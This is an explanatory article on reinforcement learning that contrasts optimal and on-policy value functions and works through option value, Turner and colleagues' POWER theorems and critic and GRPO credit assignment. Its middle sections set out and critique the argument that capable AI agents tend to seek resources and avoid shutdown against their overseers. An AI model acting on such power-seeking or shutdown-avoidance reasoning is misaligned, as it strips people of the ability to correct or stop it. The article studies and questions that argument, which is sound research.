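# Why optimal value functions reward keeping options open and on-policy learned values may not

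## What are optimal value and on-policy value?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (such as a game-playing program, a robot's controller or a language model in training) takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Nearly all methods estimate *value*, the total reward the agent can expect from a given situation onwards.

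The reward an agent "can expect" from a situation can mean two things. The optimal value is the most reward that any behaviour would collect from that situation. The on-policy value is the reward this particular agent will collect if it goes on behaving as it does. The two are equal for a perfect agent, but an imperfect agent's on-policy value can be lower than the optimal value. This can happen in a situation that leaves many courses of action open, because the agent may never take the good ones.

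### States, actions and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the expected reward R(s,a) for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its states are a high battery and a low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and running the battery flat, which means somebody has to rescue the robot, gives a reward of −3.

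A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. It gives each action in each state a probability, π(a|s). The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects from some point on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. He also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Under either interpretation, the discount affects the value of keeping options open because any reward from an option comes later, if at all, so an agent with γ = 0 would have no reason to do so.

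### Two values for the same state

Fix a policy π. The value of a state under that policy, V^π(s), is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π from then on. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards. A return is its first reward plus γ times the return from the next state, so V^π obeys an equation that ties each state's value to the values of the states after it. This is the Bellman equation:

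V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · ( R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) )

Now let the policy vary. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest V^π(s) that any policy achieves, and Q*(s,a) is likewise the largest Q^π(s,a). One might expect different states to need different policies to reach their maximum. In a finite MDP they don't: a single policy reaches it in every state at once, and Murphy notes that at least one such policy involves no randomness. V* has a Bellman equation of its own:

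V*(s) = max_a ( R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′) )

The rewards, the discount and the transition chances are the same in both lines. Only the operation over actions has changed. V^π averages over the actions, weighting each by how often the agent takes it, while V* keeps the best action and ignores the rest. For action values the change comes one step later, at the agent's next action:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q^π(s′,a′)

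Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

An average never exceeds the largest value being averaged, so V^π(s) is at most V*(s). The right-hand side of each equation also includes the values of later states, so the policy's average replaces the maximum at every state the agent might reach, and small mistakes can add up along a long path.

In Sutton and Barto's golf example, each stroke gives a reward of −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes left to play. A golfer who uses only the putter needs six strokes from the tee, so V^π there is −6. The best play is two drives and a putt, so V* is −3. The driver is available in both cases, but it adds nothing to the value of a policy that never uses it.

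Their gridworld is a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9. A special square A gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent down to the bottom edge, and every attempt to step off the grid gives a reward of −1. For an agent that moves at random, A has a value of 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward because the agent is then likely to try to step off the grid. Under the optimal policy, A has a value of 10 / (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 24.4, because the agent walks straight back up and collects the 10 every fifth step.

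V* depends only on the environment and its rewards, whereas V^π also depends on the agent. V* is very hard to compute for large problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its optimality equation would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years.

### The two-door example

The two values can differ even in a much smaller problem. At the start, the agent can Commit, which gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode, or Wait, which gives no reward and leads to a room with two doors. One door gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Before the agent enters the room, each door is equally likely to be the one with the reward, but a light inside shows which it is. The discount factor γ is 1, so delay alone does not reduce the value of a reward.

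Let q be the chance that the agent, once in the room, opens the lit door. Then:

V*(room) = max(1, 0) = 1

V^π(room) = q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0 = q

One step earlier, the agent chooses between Wait and Commit. By optimal value, Wait is worth 1 and Commit 0.6, so the agent should wait. By on-policy value, Wait is worth q, so the agent should wait only if q is above 0.6. (With a discount γ below 1, Wait is worth γq and the threshold rises to 0.6/γ.) An agent that ignores the light and picks a door at random has q = 0.5, so its on-policy values favor Commit even though the optimal values favor Wait.

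The on-policy value of 0.5 is a correct forecast of what waiting earns on average if behaviour in the room stays as it is. In that case, committing earns more (0.6). The optimal value of 1 is what waiting would be worth to an agent that had already learned to use the light.

Which action to prefer therefore depends on what else about the agent can change. McGill University's *Lecture 10*, a set of course slides, gives the test for changing a policy at one state. The agent should switch to action a in state s if and only if Q^π(s,a) is greater than V^π(s). The slides state this test for policies without randomness, but it works here too. Take an agent that always commits and has q = 0.5. At the start, Q^π(start, Wait) is 0.5 and V^π(start) is 0.6, so the agent should keep committing. In the room, opening the lit door is worth 1 and V^π(room) is 0.5, so the agent should change its policy there,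 but it never enters the room because it always commits.

### How agents learn values

An agent rarely knows the transition chances or the rewards in advance, so it has to estimate values from experience. The simplest way is to average the returns that followed each visit to a state. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, does not wait for the whole return. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the stored value of s a little towards r plus the discounted stored value of s′:

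V(s) ← V(s) + η · ( r + γV(s′) − V(s) )

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far the stored value moves. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the amount by which the step turned out better or worse than the stored value predicted. If the agent follows π throughout and keeps a separate entry for each state, the stored values converge to V^π under suitable conditions. These values are *cached*, meaning the agent can later look them up without working out the consequences again.

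Many systems learn both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value and is used in training to evaluate the actor's actions. In advantage actor-critic (A2C), which Murphy describes step by step, the critic estimates the value of the current policy. A positive TD error makes the action just taken more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose an A2C agent with q = 0.5 faces the two doors and nearly always commits, and its critic estimates these values correctly, as 0.5 for the room and close to 0.6 for the start. Whenever the agent waits, the TD error is about 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so training makes waiting a little less likely.

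Learning is *on-policy* when the agent estimates the value of the same policy that produced the data. It is *off-policy* when one policy produces the data (the behaviour policy) and the agent estimates the value of another (the target policy). Two update rules show the contrast most plainly. Both store action values, and both learn from a step in which the agent took action a in state s, received r and landed in s′. The on-policy rule is Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994:

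Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η · ( r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

The off-policy rule is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η · ( r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) )

Sarsa is named after the five things its update rule uses (s, a, r, s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Over many visits, the frequencies of the sampled a′ approach the policy's action probabilities, so the update rules differ in the same term as the Bellman equations.

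*The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) treats such rules as different ways of estimating how much the next state is worth. A third rule, Expected Sarsa, connects them by replacing Q(s′,a′) with an average of the next state's action values under any chosen target policy. If the target is the agent's own policy, learning is on-policy. If the target always takes the action with the highest stored value, the rule becomes Q-learning.

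Suppose Sarsa and Q-learning learn from the same agent, which has q = 0.5 and sometimes waits. Once the agent has learned the reward behind each door, Sarsa moves Q(start, Wait) towards 1 when the agent then opens the lit door and towards 0 when it opens the other, so the estimate hovers around 0.5. Q-learning always moves it towards the larger of the two door values, so the estimate climbs to 1. Both methods learn from the same experience, but only Q-learning estimates a higher value for waiting than for committing.

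Sutton and Barto compared Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gave a reward of −1, a fall gave −100 and sent the agent back to the start, and both agents picked a random action a tenth of the time. Q-learning learned the values of the route along the edge, which is the best route for an agent that never acts randomly, but its own random actions sometimes sent it over the cliff. Sarsa learned a longer route, further from the edge, and collected more reward per episode during training. An accurate estimate of V* can therefore be a poor guide for the agent that uses it.

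### What an option is, and why the difference matters

An *option* here means a course of action that is still available later. (In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the word means a sub-policy that the agent can launch as if it were a single action.) Exercising an option means taking that course when it is the better one. Option value is the extra value a state has because the agent can choose later, with more information, instead of now.

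In the two-door example, the information comes from the light. An agent that had to choose its door before the light came on would earn 0.5 on average, and the best agent that chooses afterwards earns 1, so half of V*(room) is option value. The on-policy value of the room includes q − 0.5 of option value, which is zero for an agent that picks at random, even though the light is on and the good door is unlocked.

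People outside reinforcement learning theory care about this distinction because of an argument about advanced AI. The argument is that, whatever an agent's goal, it will usually do better with money, computing power and assurance that nobody will switch it off, because these keep more options open. Capable agents will therefore tend to seek such things, perhaps against the wishes of the people in charge of them. Alexander Turner and his co-authors formalised the argument using a measure called POWER, which is a state's normalised optimal value averaged over many reward functions, so their version depends on V*.

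Many trained agents learn from V^π, including those trained with A2C or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that Murphy also covers among the algorithms for training language models with rewards. If such an agent uses an option badly, an accurate critic assigns the option little value, so the value estimate doesn't favour states that keep it open. But training also improves the policy, and on-policy value approaches optimal value as q approaches 1. In the two-door example, waiting becomes the better choice even by on-policy value once q passes 0.6.

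## Why does optimal value reward keeping options open?

Giving an agent another available action can raise its optimal value or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Much of the argument that capable agents will keep their options open starts from this fact, which is easy to prove but shows little about an agent with one fixed goal.

### An extra action never lowers V*

Adding an action b to one state of any finite MDP can't lower V* in any state, provided the old actions keep their rewards and transition probabilities and b has no effect unless the agent takes it. The agent can still follow any of its old policies by never taking b, and each earns the same return as before. V*(s) is the largest value that any policy achieves from s, and adding policies can't lower that maximum.

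In the state where the agent gained b, V* rises only if taking b and then acting optimally is worth more than the old V*. In the two-door example, V*(start) is 0.6 if the agent can only Commit, and adding Wait raises it to 1. An optimal agent would therefore give up a reward of up to 0.4 to keep Wait available.

On-policy value can fall when an option is added. If the room gets a third door that always gives 0, the expected reward of an agent that opens a door at random falls from 0.5 to 1/3, while V*(room) stays at 1.

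Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a version of the result that doesn't need rewards at every step. He describes a position by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about from it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position's set includes all of another's, its best lottery is at least as good, whatever the agent wants. He states that this comparison assumes the agent is certain that its goals won't change and that it will choose the best lottery later. If the agent won't choose the best lottery, the larger set shows what a better agent could do from that position.

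The proof compares a state with the same state plus one more action, but most choices don't have that structure. In the two-door example, an agent that waits can no longer Commit, so neither branch offers all the options of the other, and the proof doesn't show which to take. If Commit gave 1.1 instead of 0.6, the best policy would take it and give up both doors. Tarsney says his own theorem has the same limitation, because almost every real action closes off something that another would have left open, so set inclusion will rarely rank an agent's real options.

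### Option value

Suppose the agent has several actions whose rewards X₁, …, Xₙ are uncertain now, and it will learn them before it has to choose. Then

option value = E[ max_a X_a ] − max_a E[ X_a ]

The first term is the agent's average reward if it learns the rewards before picking the best action. The second is its average reward if it has to pick now, knowing only each action's average. The difference is never negative because the largest reward is always at least as large as the reward of the action that looks best in advance, so its average is at least as large too.

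For the two doors, the expected maximum is 1 and the maximum expectation is 0.5, so the option value is 0.5. This makes waiting better than taking the 0.6 at the start, because without the light waiting would be worth only 0.5.

The option value is positive only if the agent can learn something before it chooses. If the left door always had the reward, the agent would still have two doors, but both terms would be 1 and the option value would be 0. Economists calculate the same quantity when they value the chance to delay an investment.

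The light can't hurt an optimal agent either. As Tarsney points out, an agent can always ignore free information, so receiving it only adds strategies. The statistician I. J. Good published this result in 1966, and the argument is the same as for an extra action.

### An option that is never the best adds nothing

If the room also has a third door that always gives a reward of 0.3, the optimal agent still opens the lit door, and V*(room) is still 1. Locking the third door leaves V*(room) at 1, so an optimal agent with this reward function wouldn't give up any reward to keep that door unlocked.

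For a single reward function, an option contributes to V* only if the best policy would use it in some circumstance. The best policy would use both of the original doors at times, because each is best half of the time.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) give a general way to separate useful options from useless ones. They represent each policy by its visit distribution, a list of how often it visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Rewards in their model depend only on the state, so a policy's value is the sum over states of its visits times the reward, and V* is the largest such sum. They call a visit distribution non-dominated if it has a higher value than every other for at least one reward function and discount. They prove that removing all the dominated ones leaves V* unchanged for every reward function.

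Suppose an agent can stay in state x forever, stay in state y forever, or alternate between them. Alternating earns a weighted average of the two rewards, which is never larger than the larger of the two. No goal makes alternating better than both other options, so removing the option to alternate never lowers the optimal value.

The 0.3 door is useless under this reward function but could be the best door under another. Someone who doesn't yet know which reward function the agent will have has a reason to leave it unlocked, so the general argument for keeping options open has to average over reward functions.

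### Averaging over goals: POWER

Turner and colleagues call their measure POWER, in capitals to separate it from the everyday word. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, and R a reward function drawn from it:

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_{R∼D}[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of s for an agent with reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The remaining rewards start one step ahead, and their weights γ, γ², γ³, … add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front divides by that total, so POWER is an average reward per future step and stays finite as γ approaches 1.

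POWER, like option value, is an expected maximum. To calculate it, we draw a reward function, find the best policy for it, and then average the results over reward functions. The unknown is the agent's own goal instead of the door.

The paper works this out in a small environment. The agent starts at a junction, where it can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down, which puts it in a state it can never leave. It can't return to the junction from either room. Each room has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either the upper or the lower state, or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the lower state, because from the upper state it always moves back down on the next step. Each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1.

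After shutdown, the agent has one possible future, and its reward is a single uniform draw, which averages 1/2. In the lower state of the right-hand room, the agent has two places to rest and picks the one with the higher reward. The chance that both draws are below x is x², so the larger draw averages 1 − ∫₀¹ x² dx = 2/3. In the lower state of the left-hand room, the agent can go up when the upper reward is higher, but it must spend every second step at the bottom. Its odd-numbered steps therefore average 2/3 and its even-numbered steps average 1/2.

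| Where the agent is | What it can do next | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower state | Stay, or alternate with the upper state | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Right room, lower state | Stay, or move up and stay there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

These numbers can also be read as option value. Every state's reward averages 1/2, so a policy fixed before the reward function is known earns 1/2 per step on average in this environment, wherever it goes. The maximum expectation is therefore 1/2, while the expected maximum in the right-hand room is 2/3. The difference of 1/6 is what the agent gains from knowing the reward function before it chooses where to rest.

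A state's POWER depends on D, the distribution over reward functions. If D puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the most POWER. To say that one state has more POWER than another in general, Turner and colleagues need a way to compare states without choosing a particular D.

### Why keeping options open tends to be optimal

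Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by counting relabellings, which shuffle which state gets which reward. The environment has eight states, so a reward function with eight different rewards has 8! = 40,320 versions, including the original. They call this collection the reward function's orbit. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour it over the alternative as the other way round. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions and for POWER.

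By Proposition 6.9 in the paper, keeping options open tends, in this sense, both to lead to more POWER and to be optimal. The proof pairs up reward functions. In the junction example, one swap exchanges the rewards of the two entrances with each other, and does the same for the two upper states and the two lower states. It leaves the rewards of the junction and the shutdown state unchanged.

Going left is strictly best when the lower-left state gives a reward of 1, the lower-right gives 0.6, every other state gives 0, and γ is close to 1. Going left then earns about 1 per step, and going right earns about 0.6. Swapping the rewards of the two lower states makes going right best.

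The same swap turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Every path on the left has a matching path on the right, so after the swap the right-hand room has a path worth as much as the old best path on the left. Each path on the left is now worth what its match on the right used to be worth, which was less than that best path. Shutting down earns the same as before, so going right is now best. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so no two left-favouring reward functions turn into the same right-favouring one. At least as many reward functions therefore favour right as favour left.

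The pairing doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose the upper-right state gives 1, the lower-left gives 0.7 and all others give 0. Going right is best because the agent can rest in the upper-right state and earn 1 per step. After the swap, the upper-left state gives 1 and the lower-right gives 0.7. The agent can't rest in the upper-left state, so going left earns it only about 0.5 per step, by alternating between that state and one that gives 0. It does better by going right and resting at 0.7. Right is best in both cases because the right-hand room has a second state where the agent can rest.

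The proposition has conditions, and the example satisfies all of them:

- The futures that follow the option-rich action must contain a copy of the futures that follow the other action. "Copy" means that a single swap of states turns every future on one side into a future on the other, step by step.
- For the claim about POWER, the agent must be unable to return to the junction after taking the action with fewer options.
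- For the claim about optimality, the agent must be able to reach the states on either side only by taking one of these two actions (or an equivalent one) at the junction. If shutting down had a back door into the right-hand room, the swap would change what shutting down is worth, and it might overtake both.

Under these conditions the result holds for every discount rate. If the richer side also has a future outside the copy that is best for some reward function, then for γ strictly between 0 and 1 the tendency can't be equal in both directions.

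Turner and colleagues call these symmetries hard to satisfy. Even in their example, Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the choice between going right and shutting down, because no swap matches the two step by step. Shutting down puts the agent in its final state at once, whereas going right takes it through an entrance first.

Another result covers shutdown for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Only where such an agent ends up matters, not how it gets there. For any given resting state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. The agent therefore tends to avoid a state it can never leave, because entering it rules out all the others. When rewards in the junction example are drawn uniformly at random, shutdown can be best only if its reward is higher than those of the three other resting states, which happens at most a quarter of the time. In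 Pac-Man, death leads to a "game over" state, while survival leads to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's score.

How much this shows about real agents depends on whether it makes sense to count relabellings. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that it mostly doesn't. An agent that values shutdown at 3, the upper and lower states on the left at 2, and those on the right at 1 will shut itself down. We learn little about this agent from the fact that a relabelled version of its values would send it right.

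His other example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, and the theorem now favours entering it. If one accepts this, building Dreamland is an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. Alternatively, one could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown. Thorstad finds this reply attractive, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument that made shutdown look unlikely.

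The theorem is correct, but drawing a forecast from it is problematic. The count depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states, and on giving every assignment of rewards to those states the same weight. An agent that gets the same reward throughout Dreamland has in effect one option there, however many states the model contains. Turner and colleagues concede that some assignments may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

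### More POWER can be a detour

Optimal agents do not always go where POWER is highest. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix. The agent can go north, to a state with access to three long-run outcomes, or north-east, to a state with access to two of those three. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the northern state has POWER 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, and the north-eastern state has 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, while going north-east is optimal for 2/3.

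*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post that corrected an earlier account of the theory after objections from Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, gives an everyday example. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and still allows college afterward. Trade school therefore keeps all three careers open and has more POWER. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, the student's best career requires college two times out of three, and in those cases going to trade school first wastes time.

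The student in this story already knows which career they want. A student who had to enrol before finding out which career suited them might do well to start at trade school. POWER averages over goals as if the agent will learn its goal later, but an agent choosing the optimal action already knows its goal.

The copy condition in Proposition 6.9 avoids the problem. Reaching the two college careers through trade school takes one stage longer than reaching them directly, so the routes don't match step by step. According to the post, there is no hope of proving that agents simply seek out the future states with the most power, because what is worth doing depends on where the agent starts, and high-POWER states can be too far out of the way.

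### Skill and range of goals

The value that an agent learns from its own returns differs from the POWER in these theorems in two ways. These differences are easy to confuse because either one can make an open option lose its value.

Under a fixed reward function, V^π is what the agent will earn and V* is what the best policy would earn, so the gap between them reflects the agent's skill. In the two-door room this gap is 1 − q, where q is the chance that the agent opens the lit door. It closes if the agent learns to use the light.

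V* and POWER both assume a perfect agent, but V* measures value for one goal, while POWER averages over many. The 0.3 door adds nothing to V*(room) for the actual reward function. But if the doors led to places where the agent could rest, and the rewards were drawn uniformly, a third door would raise the room's POWER from 2/3 to 3/4. More practice at the original task doesn't close this gap, because even a perfect agent has no use for the third door in that task.

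Turner and colleagues also sketch a "suboptimal POWER" that averages over goals but uses, for each goal, the policy the agent would actually find. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that the tendency to keep options open also holds for a wide range of non-optimal decision-making procedures. Both relax the assumption that the agent acts optimally, but neither gives an agent with one goal a reason to value options that are useful only for other goals.

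An on-policy critic differs from POWER in both ways, because it estimates V^π for the one reward function used in training. The 0.3 door would gain value in the critic's estimates only if it was sometimes worth opening during training and the agent opened it.

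## When does a critic trained on the agent's own returns credit an option?

A critic trained on the agent's own returns credits an option only to the extent that the agent later uses it well. The on-policy value is lower than the optimal value by exactly the expected return the agent loses through its later mistakes.

### The gap is the cost of later mistakes

An agent that takes action a in state s gives up V*(s) − Q*(s,a) on average, even if it acts optimally from then on. This loss is zero for a best action and positive for any other.

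An agent that follows π can make a mistake now and more mistakes later, so its shortfall splits into two terms, both averaged over the actions a that π takes in s:

V*(s) − V^π(s) = E_a[ V*(s) − Q*(s,a) ] + E_a[ Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ]

The left-hand term is the cost of the present action. In the right-hand term, Q* and Q^π share the same action and the same immediate reward, so they differ only from the next state s′ onwards, and the term equals γ times the expected gap V*(s′) − V^π(s′). That gap splits in the same way, and so does the one after it. If γ is below 1 or the episode ends, what remains is a sum of costs:

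V*(s) − V^π(s) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · ( V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t) ) ], starting from s₀ = s

This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which theorists usually cite from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002); *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits work by Howard from 1960. The lemma writes the difference between any two policies' values as a sum of one policy's *advantages* (an action's value minus the value of the state, Q − V) over the states the other policy visits.

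The expectation here runs over π's own path, so a mistake in a state that the agent never reaches adds nothing to the gap. In the two-door example, let w be the probability that the agent waits. Committing costs 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Waiting costs nothing in itself, but the wrong door then costs 1, and the agent opens it with probability 1 − q. The formula gives

V*(start) − V^π(start) = (1 − w) · 0.4 + w · (1 − q)

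This agrees with the direct calculation, since V^π(start) = 0.6(1 − w) + qw and V*(start) = 1. If the agent always commits, the gap is 0.4 for any q.

The lemma also holds with the two policies exchanged, so the same gap is the sum of π's advantages along the *optimal* path. For an agent that always commits and has q = 0.5, the optimal path is to wait and then open the lit door. Under the agent's own values, waiting has an advantage of −0.1 and opening the lit door has an advantage of +0.5, for a total of 0.4. All of the gain is assigned to opening the door, and waiting, which keeps the option open, counts as a small loss.

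### How skilled the agent has to be

By the formula, waiting beats committing only once q exceeds 0.6. The agent's mistakes after waiting reduce its return by 1 − q on average, and this loss must be less than 0.4, the margin by which waiting is better under optimal play.

The same rule covers any two actions a and b. Write L(a) for the expected discounted cost of the agent's mistakes after taking a. Then

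Q^π(s,a) − Q^π(s,b) = [ Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) ] − [ L(a) − L(b) ]

An accurate critic ranks the action that keeps options open above the alternative only if that action's advantage under optimal play is larger than the extra return the agent loses to later mistakes. Keeping options open tends to make this harder because it leaves the agent more decisions to get wrong. Committing ends the episode, so L(Commit) is zero.

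The required skill rises quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose the reward lies behind five rooms in a row, each with a light and two doors, and one wrong door ends the episode with no reward. V*(start) is still 1, but the agent earns q⁵ on average from waiting, so q has to exceed 0.6^(1/5) ≈ 0.90. With ten rooms, it has to exceed 0.95. An agent that picks the right door 80% of the time would average 0.33 over the five rooms, so an accurate critic would give committing the higher value.

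A preference for waiting doesn't prove that the critic credits the choice, either. If the reward for committing were only 0.45, an agent that ignored the light would still do better to wait, because picking a door at random yields 0.5 on average. That agent gets no option value from the room.

### What the critic learns from

Training a critic reduces the squared difference between its estimate V(s) and a target computed from the agent's recent experience. Suppose the agent waits and then opens a door that gives a reward R. The table shows the value of each common kind of target for the starting state, with γ = 1.

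| Target | For the start, after waiting | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full return | R, which is 1 or 0 | Noisy |
| One-step bootstrap | V(room) | Copies any error in V(room) |
| λ-return | λR + (1 − λ)V(room) | Some of both |

PPO usually takes the λ-return, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. It gets there through *generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE, which adds up the TD errors of successive steps (δ_t, δ_{t+1} and so on) with shrinking weights:

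Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The actor uses Â_t as its advantage estimate. The critic's target is the λ-return, which is Â_t plus the critic's value estimate from before the update.

None of these targets contains a maximum over actions. R is what the agent's own choice of door earned, and V(room) is an average of such rewards. Whatever λ is, the room's estimate therefore moves towards q. (A critic can also learn from another policy's data, but that takes a correction or a different update rule.)

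More exactly, the estimate moves towards the q of recent policies. Each batch of data comes from the policy that collected it, and the critic still reflects earlier batches. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *Le Critique*, a Mistral AI study, that a critic can "temporarily fall behind a shifting policy". Suppose q rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while V(room) is still 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. After n visits to the room the estimate is 0.7 − 0.2 · 0.9ⁿ on average, so it takes seven visits to pass 0.6. An agent that waits in a tenth of its episodes needs about 70 episodes to make those visits.

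A critic that lags behind the agent undervalues options while the agent is getting better at using them, and overvalues them for a while if the agent gets worse. Developers can reduce the lag by training the critic faster. For example, in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the critic four times the actor's learning rate and trained it alone for the first 20 batches.

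### How the room's value reaches the actor

For the two doors, the GAE formula gives the action Wait an advantage of

Â(Wait) = λR + (1 − λ)V(room) − V(start)

If an agent waits in a tenth of its episodes (w = 0.1) and then opens the lit door half the time (q = 0.5), an accurate critic has V(room) = 0.5 and V(start) = 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.59. With λ = 0, the advantage estimate for Wait is always 0.5 − 0.59 = −0.09. With λ = 1, the estimate doesn't use V(room). It is +0.41 when the agent opens the lit door and −0.59 when it opens the other, which still averages −0.09. For any w and q, the average advantage of Wait is (1 − w)(q − 0.6), which is positive only when q exceeds 0.6.

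If the critic is wrong about the room, λ matters much more. Suppose V(room) is 0.8 although q is 0.5. With λ = 0, Wait gets +0.21, and training sends the agent more often into a room it can't use. With λ = 1, the average stays at −0.09. A lagging critic causes the opposite error. If q has risen to 0.7 but the critic's estimates haven't moved, the true advantage of Wait is +0.09, but it gets −0.09 with λ = 0 and +0.11 on average with λ = 1.

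An agent can still learn to wait when the advantage of Wait starts out negative, because training also improves its behaviour in the room. Suppose the probability of waiting, w, and the probability of opening the lit door, q, each depend on a single preference through the logistic function, and training takes small, exact gradient steps with the same learning rate for both. From w = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the preference for the lit door grows nearly three times as fast as the preference for waiting shrinks. By the time q reaches 0.6, w has fallen only to about 0.094, and from then on training makes waiting more likely. In real training, which learns from samples, a few unlucky episodes or a large learning rate could bring w close to zero before the agent has learned to use the light.

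The critic is usually needed only to compute advantages during training, so developers can drop it afterwards and keep the actor. Venkatraman and colleagues call the value model "an auxiliary tool for optimization". DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is an exception, because it used its value network to search for moves during play. Training makes the actor more or less likely to wait in situations like the start, but the finished agent needn't contain any estimate of what the room is worth.

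### Language models: PPO with a value head

In language-model training, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the most studied reasoning tasks, the reward comes only at the end and is 1 if an automatic check accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, V^π of a half-written answer is the probability that the model, continuing as it usually does, will reach an answer the check accepts.

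Optimal value barely distinguishes one half-written answer from another in this setting, because nearly all of them can still end in the right answer if enough length remains. Some sequence of tokens corrects the errors and states the right result. V* is therefore close to 1 for a text that leaves three methods open, for one that has settled on a single method, and for one that has just made a blunder, so an optimal writer would lose almost nothing by closing off a method. The differences in value between half-written answers come from the mistakes this particular model is likely to make next, so they appear only in V^π.

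PPO estimates V^π with a second copy of the language model, which predicts one value per token (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Developers replace the copy's output layer, which would normally choose words, with a *value head* that outputs a single number. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) report in *VinePPO* that the second copy takes 112 GB of extra GPU memory for a model with 7 billion parameters.

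### GRPO: training without a critic

Many developers now leave out the critic. *Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which became widespread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 model, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage of answer i = R_i − average reward of the group

Every token in the answer gets this same number. The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards in the group.

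A method with no estimate for intermediate states credits an option in the same way as a critic, on average. Suppose a large group of episodes starts at the two doors, with w = 0.1 and q = 0.5. The group's average reward is about 0.59. An episode that waits and finds the reward gives +0.41 to both of its actions, and one that waits and picks the wrong door gives −0.59 to both. Wait gets −0.09 on average, as it did from the accurate critic, and the probability of choosing the lit door still rises relative to the other one. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action cancels out in the average update, whether it comes from a critic or from other answers. In a small group of K answers, each answer's own reward is part of the average, but Venkatraman and colleagues show that this only scales the advantages by (K − 1)/K. The threshold therefore stays at 0.6.

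GRPO's drawback is that its credit is noisier. An accurate critic with λ = 0 gives Wait a credit of −0.09 in every waiting episode, while GRPO gives it either +0.41 or −0.59. With GRPO, it takes about 31 waiting episodes before the average of −0.09 is even one standard error from zero.

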